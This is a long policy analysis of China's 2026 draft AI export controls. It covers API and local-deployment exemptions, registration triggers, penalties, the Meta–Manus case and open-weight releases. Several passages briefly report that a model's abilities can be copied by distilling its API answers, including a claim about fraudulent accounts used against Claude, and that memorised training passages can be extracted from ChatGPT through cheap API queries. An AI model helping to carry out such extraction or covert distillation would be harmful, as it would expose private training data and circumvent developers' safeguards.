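The full model is far too large for a phone. A version with 8 billion parameters, one 250th of the original's, would take up 4 gigabytes if stored at half a byte per parameter, which a good phone can handle. Developers usually make such a version by distillation.

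For this version the exemption is hardly necessary. It is far below the size limit and would almost certainly be below the computation threshold and outside the world's top ten, so the firm could export it freely in any case. The exemption makes a difference in less comfortable cases:

- **A compressed copy of the full model.** Developers can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely. This is called quantisation, and it leaves the number of parameters unchanged. At two bits each, 2 trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. In 2025 Apple began selling a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, which could only just hold them. The copy would perform worse, but it would still be the restricted model, running on a user's own device.
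- **A small model that ranks in the top ten.** Its rank would make it restricted even if it ran on a laptop.
- **A small model trained on important data.** The data test applies to models of any size, and exempting this one because it is light would defeat the test's purpose.

The Chinese terms add to the difficulty, because the spokesperson described both the controlled installation and the exempt one as "local" (本地). The exempt kind is also "device-side" (端侧), a term that normally refers to phones, personal computers, cars and similar equipment. A server in the bank's basement is presumably not such a device, but a powerful workstation under an analyst's desk might be.

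MOFCOM could define "light" by the type of device, but devices improve every year, so more capable models would qualify over time. A maximum number of parameters would be easier to check and would exclude compressed copies of the largest models. The ministries would still need an explicit exception to address the problem of important data.

### Custom versions and resale

The Jakarta bank may want a model adapted to its own lending rules. The firm could fine-tune the model, which means briefly training it further on examples from the bank. If the firm does this in Hangzhou and keeps the adapted model there, the bank still receives only answers and the firm needs no licence. But the bank would have to send its examples to China, which Indonesian law or its own policies might not allow. If the firm instead delivers the adapted weights, it exports a model as large as the original and under the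 same restrictions.

Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and store what the model learns during fine-tuning in a small extra file, called an adapter. An adapter with 0.1% as many parameters as the 2-trillion-parameter model would have 2 billion. It is useless without the original, so sending it to the bank gives away very little of the restricted model, but it contains weights produced with the firm's methods. MOFCOM's answers do not cover this case. It would be sensible to exempt the adapter from the controls unless the bank already has the original.

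Fine-tuning also involves know-how. If the firm gives the bank its training software and a manual so that the bank can adapt models itself, training methods leave China even though no weights do. 刘, 蒋 and colleagues advise companies to check for such transfers whenever a foreign entity will keep using training methods, technical documents or support services developed in China. Whether the firm would need a licence depends on whether the methods count as "core technologies" of a large model.

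A foreign cloud provider can resell the model in two ways. It may pass requests on to Hangzhou and add its own charge, in which case the weights stay there. Or it may run the model on its own machines, which often suits its customers better. That would be local deployment on someone else's cloud, and the firm would need an ordinary licence even if the bank noticed no difference between the two services. One licence might not be enough, because large cloud providers copy popular models to data centres in several countries, and it is unclear from the published answers whether each new location would count as another export from China.

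### Engineers abroad

Technology can also leave China when an employee explains it to a foreign customer. If the Hangzhou firm sends an engineer to Jakarta to connect the bank's software to the API, the engineer is explaining how to use a product. But an engineer who explains how the firm kept a very large training run stable may teach the bank something restricted, even though no file has crossed the border. MOFCOM's test could cover that explanation, because the Regulations already include technical services in their definition of technology export.

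The State Council's rules on outbound investment are more explicit. According to the law firm Zhong Lun's newsletter, *中伦e简报* (2026), they forbid investors to move prohibited technology abroad, or restricted technology without permission, by sending technical staff, organising people to work abroad, giving technical guidance across the border or arranging cross-border training. The firm warns that a company that sets up a foreign research centre, or sends engineers to train foreign employees, has to check what those people will pass on as well as complete the investment filing.

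These rules apply to companies that invest abroad, so they would cover the firm if it opened an Indonesian subsidiary and sent its own engineers there. For a single visit to a customer, the Regulations' wording on technical services is probably the better basis for counting the visit as an export. The engineer's location should make no difference, because a video call from Hangzhou could transfer the same knowledge.

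Moving a whole team abroad is riskier. 刘, 蒋 and colleagues list it among the arrangements most likely to cause trouble, but only where the foreign entity actually obtains, controls or keeps using core algorithms, training frameworks or technical materials developed in China. On this reading, the move alone is not an export. Such a rule seems hard to follow exactly, because researchers who have built one model will use what they learned to build the next. The lawyers recommend deciding early which entity will handle research, training, deployment and operation, and letting the foreign entity develop its applications independently.

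### Training a new model on the answers

Distillation is the largest gap in the transfer test. The bank, or a competitor posing as a customer, could send the model many questions through the API, save the answers, and train its own model to give similar ones. Each answer leaves China legally, and together they may transfer much of the model's ability even though the weights never leave the country.

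DeepSeek has shown that training a smaller model on a larger one's answers can work well. In January 2025 it trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems answered by its R1 model. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1, which has 671 billion. At DeepSeek's launch price of $2.19 per million tokens, 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would have cost an API customer about $8,800.

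DeepSeek was distilling its own model, but developers complain that others distill theirs without permission. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

Under the approach that 刘, 蒋 and colleagues described in April, officials might have treated large-scale distillation as an export, because the test was whether capability had really moved. MOFCOM's October answer makes this difficult because it exempts API calls regardless of their number or what the customer does with the outputs. The ministries could add conditions on either, but an official looking at a single output could not tell whether the bank would use it to judge a loan or to train a model. Providers can notice distillation more easily, because they can see when an account sends millions of unusually varied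 questions.

A complete ban would also fit poorly with the exemption for light versions. That exemption lets the Hangzhou firm distil its own model and give the result to the bank, so the ministries evidently accept that some of the model's ability will spread this way.

The gap's effect is limited because the customer needs a capable model of its own to start from and cannot learn from the answers how the original developer designed or trained the larger model. Several of the strongest Chinese models also have public weights, so customers can distil them without an API. The gap would mainly hurt developers of closed models, which already have commercial reasons to forbid distillation in their contracts and look for signs of it.

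### Prohibited models

The spokesperson exempted API calls and the other services for "restricted" large models. The spokesperson did not mention prohibited models, so it is unclear whether a company may offer foreign customers access to a model trained on core data.

The logic of the transfer test favours the same treatment, because if the model stays in China, no prohibited technology has left the country, whichever part of the Catalogue lists it. But the spokesperson worded the test in terms of restricted technology, and the ban has a different purpose from the capability thresholds. Keeping the weights in China protects a developer's technological lead fairly well but protects secret training data much less, because a model can repeat that data in its answers. In 2023 researchers extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT with about $200 worth of API requests.

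The wording of the ban also suggests that it covers API access, since an API is a service. 华尔街见闻 quotes the ban as covering large models that "provide services" after training on China's core data, and Token Runner translates the phrase as models "offered as a service". Those words may only separate models in commercial use from research prototypes, but it would be strange to define a prohibited technology by the services it provides and then exempt the most common way of providing them.

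Models trained on important data are restricted and could also leak that data, but the spokesperson's answer allows API access to them from abroad. China's rules on data exports would still apply if a model's answers contained important data. A leak of core data would be more serious, and a developer that relied on the exemption for a model trained on such data would be taking a considerable legal risk. It is also unclear whether the exemption covers the prohibited agents for critical infrastructure, defence and government work. For example, MOFCOM has not explained whether a foreign grid operator could use one through a website without receiving the software.

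## Registration before export, in force since 16 October 2026

MOFCOM's answers on APIs and local deployment describe rules that will apply once the ministries revise the Catalogue. Until then, the one new duty for exporters of the 40 technologies is to register each export with MOFCOM beforehand. The form is short, but the duty also covers some company sales in which no technology leaves China. It is unclear what happens to an exporter that does not register.

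### Filling in the form

The exporter takes four steps:

1. It decides whether its technology is one of the 40.
2. It decides whether the transaction is of a kind that needs registration.
3. It enters the details in the technology trade section of MOFCOM's online system.
4. It goes ahead with the export.

The exporter can be a person or a company, because the Foreign Trade Law covers both. An engineer who owns a patent on a listed chip design would have to register before selling it abroad.

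The first step can be the hardest because it means applying thresholds such as a place in the world's top ten. In ordinary licensing, the authorities make their own assessment and may call a technical review meeting if the classification is disputed, according to CTILS's *FAQs regarding China Technology Import and Export Control* (2025), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. For the temporary duty, MOFCOM has only invited companies with problems to consult either ministry, in answers published by 新华网.

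A cautious company might register every technology that could be covered. But by registering a technology, the company tells MOFCOM that it thinks the technology may be listed, which would make it harder to argue that it isn't when a licence is at stake.

The form, Annex 2 to the announcement, is called the "Technology Export Information Registration Form". According to the main text, published by 商务部, the exporter mainly has to give:

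- basic information about itself and the recipient
- the destination country or region
- the technology and its intended use
- the expected value of the export

An exporter can put several technologies on one form if it sends them to the same recipient at the same time. A company that licenses a chip design and a cluster management system to one buyer in Riyadh and another in Dubai would need two forms, not four. If the buyers pay royalties on future sales, the company has to estimate the value.

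This information is commercially sensitive, especially before a deal is public. Article 15 of the Foreign Trade Law requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential, and Article 78 sets disciplinary or criminal penalties for leaking them.

Because the duty includes unfinished exports, a company that agreed in June 2026 to deliver a listed technology in three parts, and had delivered two by mid-October, has to register before delivering the third. It is less clear whether a five-year licence counts as unfinished. The recipient may have received all the files on the first day, but its right to use them continues, and the announcement does not define when such an export is complete.

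### The four triggers

Registration is required in four situations:

| Trigger | Simple case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of ownership abroad | Selling a patent to a German company | Assigning it to the firm's own subsidiary in Singapore |
| Licence for use abroad | Licensing a training method to a Korean company | Letting a foreign subsidiary use the method |
| The owner or actual controller of technology in China becomes a foreign party | An American company buys a Chinese start-up | The start-up's founder becomes a foreign citizen |
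| Other cases that MOFCOM expressly names | – | – |

Transfers within a corporate group appear to be covered, since the announcement makes no exception for them. According to CTILS, the rules on technology exports still apply to the sale or licensing of a patent after it is published. However, the draft's exemption for AI technology in the public domain complicates this for the new entries.

The third trigger is the most unusual because it can apply even if the technology does not move. If an American company buys 60% of a start-up in Hangzhou, the start-up's code may stay on the same server, but a foreign company now controls it. The announcement does not define "actual controller", but China's Company Law uses the term for anyone who can in fact direct a company through investment, agreements or other arrangements. Under that definition, a foreign fund with 20% of the shares and a veto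 over new debt would probably not trigger registration, but one that could also appoint most of the board might.

The meaning of "foreign party" is also unclear in some cases. Hong Kong is a separate customs territory to which the Foreign Trade Law does not apply, and Chinese trade rules generally treat it as outside the mainland. A company that transfers its patents to a Hong Kong holding company before listing its shares there will therefore probably have to register.

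These triggers do not match MOFCOM's later test of whether technology moves out of China. If a Chinese developer runs a restricted model on a server it rents in Indonesia, the future rules would treat this as local deployment. But the developer may not have to register now, because it has not sold the model, licensed it or come under foreign control. MOFCOM could close this gap through the fourth trigger.

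A developer's terms of service often license API customers to use its service, which could be read as a licence for use abroad. MOFCOM's exemption for API calls does not apply yet. But it would be odd to require registration for thousands of API customers now and then exempt them all. These customers also never receive the technology.

### Registration and licensing

Chinese law already required exporters to register contracts for freely exportable technology. For now, the 40 technologies are legally classed as freely exportable unless an older entry covers them, so an exporter may have to register twice, once before the export and once after the contract takes effect.

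| | Contract registration | Temporary registration | Export licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Free | The 40 in the draft | Restricted |
| Timing | Within 60 days after the contract takes effect | Before the export | Before substantive negotiations, and again after signing |
| Official approval | None | None mentioned | Required in both rounds |
| Contract without it | Valid | Probably valid | Not in effect |

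The entry "probably valid" is based on China's Civil Code, which voids contracts that break certain mandatory rules in laws and administrative regulations. The announcement is neither a law nor an administrative regulation, but a court could link the registration duty to the Foreign Trade Law.

A completed registration does not mean that officials have judged the export to be safe, but some press coverage has confused registration with approval. For example, ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes the registrations of DeepSeek and MiniMax as an "approval".

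### Whether MOFCOM can stop an export

The announcement gives MOFCOM no power to refuse a registration, and sets no waiting period or deadline for processing a form. If the online system rejected an entry as incomplete, or an official kept asking for more detail, the exporter would have to decide whether it had "registered" and could proceed.

Banks could also cause delays. To receive payment from abroad for freely exportable technology, exporters already have to show their bank a contract registration certificate, according to CTILS. Banks or local commerce bureaus could start asking for proof of the temporary registration too, though MOFCOM has not told them to.

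To block a deal outright, MOFCOM would have to use another power, Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law, which allows it to temporarily prohibit or restrict exports of specific technologies outside the Catalogue if the State Council approves. MOFCOM would learn from registrations when to use this power.

This matters most for the 14 technologies that the draft would prohibit. Until the ban takes effect, the Catalogue allows a company to register and export a model trained on core data, although the data laws may still prevent it. The draft gives such companies a reason to export quickly. If several of them registered large transfers in the same month, MOFCOM could ask the State Council for a temporary ban without waiting for the final Catalogue.

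The announcement does not protect registered deals that are still under way when the revised Catalogue takes effect. If the third delivery in the June 2026 contract fell after that date, the exporter would presumably need a licence for it, or have to cancel it if the technology had become prohibited.

### The penalty for not registering

Neither the announcement nor the spokesperson's answers mention a penalty. The revised Foreign Trade Law, in force since 1 March 2026, provides for two very different ones.

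Under Article 72, MOFCOM warns companies that fail to register a contract for free technology and orders them to correct this. If they refuse, it can fine them up to 50,000 yuan (about $7,000).

Article 73 covers exports of prohibited technology and unlicensed exports of restricted technology. It also covers failure to carry out "necessary measures" under Article 18, which lists the grounds for trade restrictions, including national security. If no other law or regulation sets the penalty, MOFCOM confiscates the illegal gains. If the gains are at least 500,000 yuan, it adds a fine of one to five times that amount. If they are smaller or there are none, the maximum fine is 500,000 yuan. Serious violations that amount to a crime can be prosecuted.

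If a company licensed a listed technology for 20 million yuan without registering, and the whole fee counted as illegal gains, under Article 73 it would lose the 20 million and also pay a fine of 20 million to 100 million yuan. Under Article 72, it could register late and pay nothing.

Article 73 seems the better fit because the spokesperson based the duty on Articles 18 and 20, while Article 72 refers only to the ordinary contract registration in Article 17. The phrase "other necessary measures" in Article 18 is recent. The older law referred only to restricting or prohibiting trade, so a duty to register would have been harder to base on it.

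For a company that earns much of its revenue abroad, the other penalties may be worse than the fine. Under Article 73, the authorities can also refuse its licence applications for three years or ban it from the relevant exports for one to three years. During a ban, customs must stop clearing the goods concerned and banks must stop handling the related payments under Article 77.

### Enforcing a list that is still a draft

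The duty to register is already in force, although the Catalogue is still a draft. The announcement applies the duty to the technologies in its own annex, so MOFCOM can enforce it before the Catalogue is final.

A company could still object that MOFCOM is using a consultation document to define an offence, but this looks weak as a challenge to the whole registration duty. Article 20 allows temporary bans and restrictions outside the Catalogue, and arguably lighter measures such as registration, if the State Council approves. The ministries say in the announcement that they had approval, but not who gave it. Article 18 also supports the duty, because its last ground covers other cases in which measures are needed.

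It is stronger in individual cases, because a large fine would be hard to justify for a start-up whose model is in the top ten on one public list but not on another, or whose agent passes one benchmark and fails another. Under Article 79, the start-up could ask for an administrative review or sue, though few companies will want to sue the ministry that issues their licences.

The final text may also drop an entry or raise a threshold. A company that failed to register a technology in November 2026 violated the registration requirement in force at the time, even if the final text no longer covers that technology. However, China's Administrative Penalty Law generally applies a newer rule if it is more lenient, and the company could argue that the ministries had decided the technology needed no control.

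### Manus

The case closest to the third trigger is Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent, which the Chinese authorities reversed before the draft existed. Butterfly Effect, the start-up that made Manus, launched it in March 2025 and moved from China to Singapore that summer. Meta announced the purchase that December, for $2–2.5 billion according to 荣, and planned to build Manus into its own products, including its Meta AI assistant.

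Within two weeks, in January 2026, MOFCOM announced that it would examine whether the purchase complied with the rules on export controls, technology exports and outbound investment. Two months later, Chinese authorities barred Manus's chief executive from leaving the country, according to press reports cited by the Japanese export-control centre CISTEC (2026).

In April, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, prohibited the purchase through its office for security reviews of foreign investment and ordered the parties to withdraw from it. In August, Manus announced that it had ended the arrangement with Meta and would again operate as an independent company.

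荣 describes the move to Singapore as setting up a shell company to sell Chinese technology to an American buyer. The Fudan Development Institute, a think tank in Shanghai, called the method "going abroad by taking a bath", meaning the company tried to wash off its Chinese origin. The order shows that the authorities did not accept that the move had ended the company's ties to China.

If the October rules had applied from the start, Manus could plausibly have met the draft's thresholds for agents. The company demonstrated 100 agents working at once in July 2025, and the draft's figure is 60, though the draft also requires a level of consistency.

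The rules would have applied first to the move. The Chinese company would have had to register under the first or second trigger if it had assigned or licensed its code to the Singapore company. If it had moved only its engineers, who then wrote new software in Singapore, none of the first three triggers would clearly have applied.

Meta's purchase is an imperfect fit for the third trigger, which applies when the owner or controller of technology in China becomes a foreign party. If the technology already belonged to the Singapore company, its owner was foreign before the purchase, and the technology was arguably no longer in China. MOFCOM could argue that Chinese founders had really controlled the technology and that control then passed to an American company. This argument works for any code or research still in China but is weaker for the rest. The trigger would apply most clearly to a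 company that stayed in China and sold itself directly to Meta.

Registration alone would not have stopped the move or the sale, because Manus could have filed the forms and continued. But it would have given MOFCOM notice about half a year before Meta's announcement, when there was no American purchase to undo. Under the final Catalogue, a transfer of listed agent technology to Singapore would need a licence, which MOFCOM could refuse.

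The penalty would not have deterred the founders much either. Companies often transfer technology to their own subsidiaries for little or no money. If the Chinese company gained nothing from the transfer, the maximum fine under Article 73 would have been 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000, while the sale was worth at least $2 billion. A ban on exporting from China would also have mattered less to a business that was leaving the country. The penalty would be a stronger deterrent if MOFCOM could treat part of the sale price as illegal gains.

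Investment review therefore remains the stronger tool for undoing a completed deal. Its decisions are final under China's Foreign Investment Law, so companies cannot challenge them as they can challenge decisions made under the Foreign Trade Law. But it applies only when a foreign investor acquires something. If a start-up moves abroad under its existing owners, there may be no investment to review, but registration would cover the move if the start-up transferred its technology.

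Officials also have more power over the people involved than they did when the Manus case began. According to CISTEC, State Council rules in force since 15 September 2026 give them a clear legal basis for barring people from leaving China if they may endanger national security. Officials do not first have to show a breach of export rules.

### The July 2026 rules on outbound investment

The State Council closed another part of the gap with its Provisions on Outbound Investment, which took effect on 1 July 2026. Yu and Zhang (2026) note in *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* that the Provisions impose requirements on related exports of goods, technologies, services and data, as well as on the investment itself. One requirement is the ban on transferring controlled technology through staff or training.

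According to 荣, the investment rules govern what companies do with their people and shares, while the Catalogue determines which technologies count as core national assets.

The investment rules therefore depend on the Catalogue. An agent developer that opened a Singapore subsidiary in December 2026 and sent its engineers there would have to comply with the investment rules. But because high-performance agents are not yet a restricted technology, the ban on moving restricted technology through staff would apply only once the revised Catalogue took effect. Until then, the developer would have to register if it transferred or licensed its existing software to the subsidiary, but might not have to register the engineers' knowledge.

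If both sets of rules had been fully in force in 2025, Manus would have found it much harder to leave China. It would have needed a licence to transfer its software, and could not have avoided that requirement by sending its engineers to teach the same methods in Singapore.

### Deals already under way

Leonhard Xu, a consultant at the Berlin firm Sinolytics, expects the draft's full effect to take time to assess and notes that export control usually does not mean a ban, according to China Money Network (2026). Ting Peng, a trade compliance partner at BZW Law Firm, warns that the registration duty goes beyond traditional technology transfers and could affect cross-border investment, intellectual property transactions and corporate deals, particularly in biopharmaceuticals.

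Registration can cover many more drug deals than the proposed bans would. Of 121 cross-border deals by Chinese companies in the first seven months of 2026, only about five transferred ownership, according to broker research summarised in 中财网's *生物医药技术出口新规落地* (2026). Most of the others licensed rights abroad. A ban on ownership transfers would not affect these licences, but the second trigger covers any that include a listed technology.

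Because of the third trigger, a foreign fund buying control of a Chinese AI company now also has to check whether any of the company's technology is on the draft list, and who will register the change. The announcement requires the "technology exporter" to register. The exporter is easy to identify when a company sells a patent, but when founders sell their shares, it could be the founders or the company whose technology comes under foreign control. The parties would benefit from settling this in the contract.

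The parties should also plan for the possibility that the deal will become subject to licensing before it closes. CTILS recommends making a contract for restricted technology conditional on official approval and settling its main terms before the first application. If the price, scope or licence length changes later, officials may treat the signed contract as a different transaction and send the parties back to the first round. A letter of intent is typically valid for up to three years, which gives the parties some time to negotiate once they have it.

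The licensing procedure is designed for parties that have not yet begun substantive negotiations. MOFCOM has not explained how it will treat those that negotiated and signed a contract during the registration period, when the technology did not yet need a licence. The final Catalogue could let them go straight to the second round of licensing. Otherwise, they would have to apply from the beginning with a contract they had already signed.

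The choice of governing law could also affect approval. In one case that the King & Wood Mallesons lawyers handled, officials asked the parties to replace a neutral country's law with Chinese law. Officials later accepted neutral law in some other cases, and the lawyers now see a relatively good chance of approval for Hong Kong or Singapore law. They advise against choosing the law of the foreign buyer's country.

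## Open-weight models and their users outside China

Anyone outside China can download the weights of Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and many other Chinese models and run them without contacting the developer. The draft would not restrict models that are already public, but a developer would need an automatic licence before publishing a new restricted model.

### Two rules for open models

MOFCOM's spokesperson stated two separate rules in the answers that 新华网 published:

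| | Public-domain exclusion | Automatic licence |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI technology that is already public, for example through an open-source release or an academic paper | The act of releasing AI technology as open source |
| Controlled export? | No | Yes, if the technology is restricted |
| What the developer has to do | Nothing | File before the release |

Press reports often mention only the exclusion or only the simplified licensing. 荣 reassures readers by citing the exclusion alone, which could suggest that developers may publish whatever they like. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions only the simplified licensing, so readers might think that long-published models need a licence too.

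Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Under the draft, a hospital in Nairobi that had already downloaded the model's weights could keep using them, and other hospitals could still download them. Moonshot could presumably also install the published version on the hospital's servers without a licence, because that version is already public. It would have to check whether any unpublished software it added, for example to make the model run faster, needed a licence.

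The exclusion would not cover the next version. If Moonshot trained a successor with more than 2 trillion parameters, it would have to file before publishing the weights. If it kept the weights private and installed the model at the hospital, it would need an ordinary licence.

Even a small update could require a new filing. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 for another week to improve its Swahili, the new version would have the same design and the same 2.8 trillion parameters, but its weights would not yet be public. Developers often publish such updates. DeepSeek released improved versions of both V3 and R1 within about four months of the originals. A licence that covered a model and its minor updates would save a lot of paperwork.

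For models derived from a public one, it matters where the work is done. A company in Paris that fine-tunes its copy of Kimi K3 and publishes the result moves no technology out of China, so MOFCOM's transfer test does not cover it. A student in Shenzhen who fine-tunes the same model produces new, unpublished weights inside China. Those weights would still be over the size limit, so the student would apparently have to file before uploading them.

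The exclusion, as MOFCOM describes it, also does not require the original release to have been legal. A developer that published a restricted model without a licence would break the rules, but other people in China could then argue that the weights were public and that they were free to pass them on. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers leaks. In March 2023, for example, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, although Meta had given them only to approved researchers. A leak is not an open-source release, so a leaked Chinese model might legally remain restricted even if thousands of people had copies.

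### Methods, code and academic papers

Most developers publish a model's weights and a technical paper but keep the training code, data and records of failed attempts private. The exclusion covers only the parts that have become public.

The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report", for example, explains how the company spread work evenly among the model's experts. During training, the system adjusts a number for each expert so that it chooses busy experts less often and idle ones more often. A DeepSeek engineer could explain this method to a foreign partner without needing a licence. The exclusion would not cover an unpublished improvement to the method, or notes on which settings had caused earlier training runs to fail, so the company would have to decide whether these count as "core technologies" of a large model.

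In February 2025 DeepSeek published DeepEP, software that speeds up communication between chips when they train or run a mixture-of-experts model. The draft restricts communication technology for large computing clusters, but the exclusion would cover DeepEP because it is already public.

The exclusion expressly covers technology already published in papers, but the spokesperson's list of cases for automatic licences includes only open-source release. A researcher who describes a restricted training method for the first time at a foreign conference would be exporting it, and would not clearly qualify for either the exclusion or an automatic licence. MOFCOM probably did not intend this gap, since it says it wants to support international exchange. It could close the gap by adding academic publication to the list.

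### What counts as open source

The spokesperson did not define "open source", and software developers use the term more strictly than most journalists covering AI. The best-known definition, from the Open Source Initiative, an American non-profit, requires that anyone may use the software for any purpose. The organisation's 2024 definition for AI also requires developers to release the training code and detailed information about the training data.

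**Limits on commercial use.** Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both introduced revenue-sharing clauses, 钛媒体 reported in August 2026. In the exclusion, "public domain" more plausibly means publicly available than owned by nobody, which is its meaning in copyright law. An official could use the copyright meaning, and object that a model with a revenue-sharing clause is not open source either. But DeepSeek also keeps the copyright in the models it publishes under permissive licences, so the exclusion would then cover almost no models. A foreign laboratory can still download and study the weights of a model with a payment clause, so controlling such a model would protect nothing.

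A foreign cloud company might sign a separate contract with Moonshot for the right to sell access to Kimi K3. The contract would transfer no new technology, so the exclusion should still apply once the revised Catalogue takes effect. Until then, Moonshot may have to register the contract as a licence for use abroad.

Most leading Chinese models would not count as open source if the term required published training data. 荣 calls DeepSeek-V4-Pro fully open source because its weights are published and its licence is permissive. This broader meaning also fits better with MOFCOM's stated aim of supporting open-source AI. Under it, the exclusion would cover the weights, and the unpublished training data would remain subject to China's data laws.

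Some developers ask users to give their name and accept conditions before downloading a model. If everyone who does so gets access, the release is still open in practice. If the developer checks each request by hand and refuses most, the arrangement is closer to private licensing, and the developer might need an ordinary licence.

This could complicate staged releases, such as that of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which Wagner and Lindblad listed in the newsletter *AI Safety in China* in September 2026. A developer might want to give the weights to a few foreign security researchers before publishing them. That first step would be safer than immediate publication, but it might not count as open source and could take much longer to license. MOFCOM could avoid this by letting one automatic licence cover all stages of a planned release.

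### Models trained on core or important data

A developer could not openly release a large model trained on core data, because the draft would prohibit its export and automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies.

The ban may not cover such models if they are published before the revised Catalogue takes effect. A model published in December 2026 would already be public when the ban began, so on a literal reading the exclusion would cover it. The developer might still have broken the data laws. The ministries could close this gap by stating that the exclusion does not apply to prohibited technologies.

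A model trained on important data would be restricted, whatever its size. According to the spokesperson, open releases of AI technology in general would get automatic licences, and the spokesperson made no exception for these models. As with flaw-finding tools, a company could therefore publish such a model worldwide more easily than it could install it at one foreign bank.

This conflicts with the aim of protecting the data, since a developer cannot add a filter to published weights to stop people extracting memorised passages. China's data rules may provide a second check if officials decide that weights need the same security assessment as any important data people can recover from them. A cautious developer would test for memorised passages before filing, though a test cannot prove that none exist.

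### Whether officials could withhold an automatic licence

MOFCOM says that exporters will "basically" be able to file and export, which leaves some room for refusal. It must grant automatic licences for goods that companies may trade freely, but an open release would involve a restricted technology, for which MOFCOM has not made the same guarantee.

Officials who wanted to stop a release could dispute whether it qualifies. They might decide that a revenue-sharing clause means a model is not open source, or ask for proof that the training set contains no core data, which the developer could hardly provide for trillions of tokens. They could also informally ask the company to wait, and few companies would refuse.

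The ministries could go further and remove open release from the list of automatic cases. Developers would then have to use the ordinary two-round procedure, which requires a signed contract with the foreign party in the second round. This could amount to a ban on open release, because a developer that publishes weights for everyone has no particular foreign party to sign with and, without a new procedure, could not complete the application.

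The temporary registration form has a milder version of the same problem. It requires the recipient, destination and intended use, but anyone anywhere can download an openly released model and use it for almost anything.

### The DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations

On 22 October 2026, six days after the announcement, 玉渊谭天 reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed open releases and overseas licensing. If this is accurate, registration took less than a week. The report also suggests that companies have to register open releases. The published list of triggers does not mention open releases by name, but an open licence could count as permission to use Chinese technology abroad.

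Little independent evidence supports the report. AsiaOne attributes the news entirely to the state-linked account 玉渊谭天, and neither company immediately replied to Reuters. The account does not name the models or the foreign licensees, or give the release dates, so outsiders cannot check which published files the registrations covered. Reuters described the registrations as "state approval", a term the Chinese text does not use.

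DeepSeek's models were already available abroad, as ChinaTechNews points out, so the registrations did not open a new market for the company. The registrations may have been more valuable as a signal. In a second post, on 23 October, 玉渊谭天 said that internet users overseas were urging the developers of other Chinese open-source models to follow.

GLM-5.3's weights were public by 22 October. The model is easier to check, but it is weak evidence of how the new rules work, because Zhipu may have published the weights before 16 October or judged that the model met none of the thresholds. Registrations also do not show how officials would handle a licence application.

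### How widely people use Chinese open models

Downloads are the broadest measure of how much Chinese open models are used. Hugging Face, the American website where most developers share open models, reported in March 2026 that Chinese models had accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found a share of 17% for the year to August 2025, slightly more than the American share of 16%. The two figures may rest on different methods, so the real increase could be smaller than it looks. Downloads can also overstate use, because automated systems may download the same model thousands of times.

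Derived models are a better sign that developers are building on Chinese technology. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, and more derivatives of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined. Many of these are experiments with few users, but some support large products. In March 2026 the American company behind Cursor, a popular programming tool, acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

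Chinese models had handled more traffic than American ones for five consecutive weeks by 7 April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, according to OpenRouter data in *Agent驱动全球模型厂MaaS收入爆发，国产模型各有优势*, a broker's report by Zhang and Chen (2026). Zhang and Chen mainly credit low prices, which they attribute to efficient model designs and to companies' willingness to sell at close to cost to gain market share.

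The OpenRouter figures do not represent the whole market, since large companies often buy directly from a developer or cloud provider. They also combine two kinds of use that the draft treats differently. Some requests go to the Chinese developer's own servers, which the draft would not affect. Others go to companies outside China that run downloaded weights and depend on future open releases.

Figures for company use are less reliable. Martin Casado, a partner at the American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated in 2025 that about 80% of start-ups using open models used Chinese ones. He put the share of start-ups using open models at 20–30%, which implies that 16–24% of all start-ups used Chinese open models. People often misquote his estimate as 80% of all start-ups. The estimate was one investor's impression of the companies seeking funding, not a survey result.

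If China stopped new releases, these users would keep the models they already had but stop receiving better ones. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so a company that could no longer download new Moonshot models would typically fall one version behind within six months. It could move to another open model or, unless its data has to stay in-house, pay for API access, though either change would cost money.

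### The tiered scheme that experts proposed

Before the draft appeared, some reports suggested that China was considering a tiered system that would keep its most advanced models inside the country. The original source is a July 2026 Reuters article, which The Straits Times carried as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The article describes two separate discussions.

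The first was MOFCOM's consultation with AI companies, which the National Development and Reform Commission also attended. It covered both open and closed models, and two people familiar with the talks said any limits might apply only to future models.

The tiers came from a roundtable of Chinese legal experts in May. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of it, which gives the idea some standing but does not make it government policy. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* also calls the tiers an unofficial proposal.

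The October draft is milder at every level:

| Technology | Experts' proposal | The draft's rule for open release |
|---|---|---|
| Basic open-source tools | Simple filing | No filing |
| More advanced technology | Security review | Automatic licence if restricted |
| The most sensitive frontier models | No public release, or domestic use only | Automatic licence unless prohibited |

A domestic-only release would be hard to enforce. The developer could limit downloads to users in mainland China, but any of them could upload the weights to a foreign website. Officials could punish that person but could not retrieve the copies. They could reliably keep a model inside China only by stopping its developer from publishing the weights at all.

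### Whether the releases will continue

Some observers expect the draft to change little. 玉渊谭天 says the draft is meant to draw boundaries and that companies can continue with their commercial plans. China also has good reasons to keep models open. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that open releases put Chinese technology into products around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud services, and help start-ups attract investors and staff. Open releases also help developers that are short of chips, because users who download a model run it on their own hardware.

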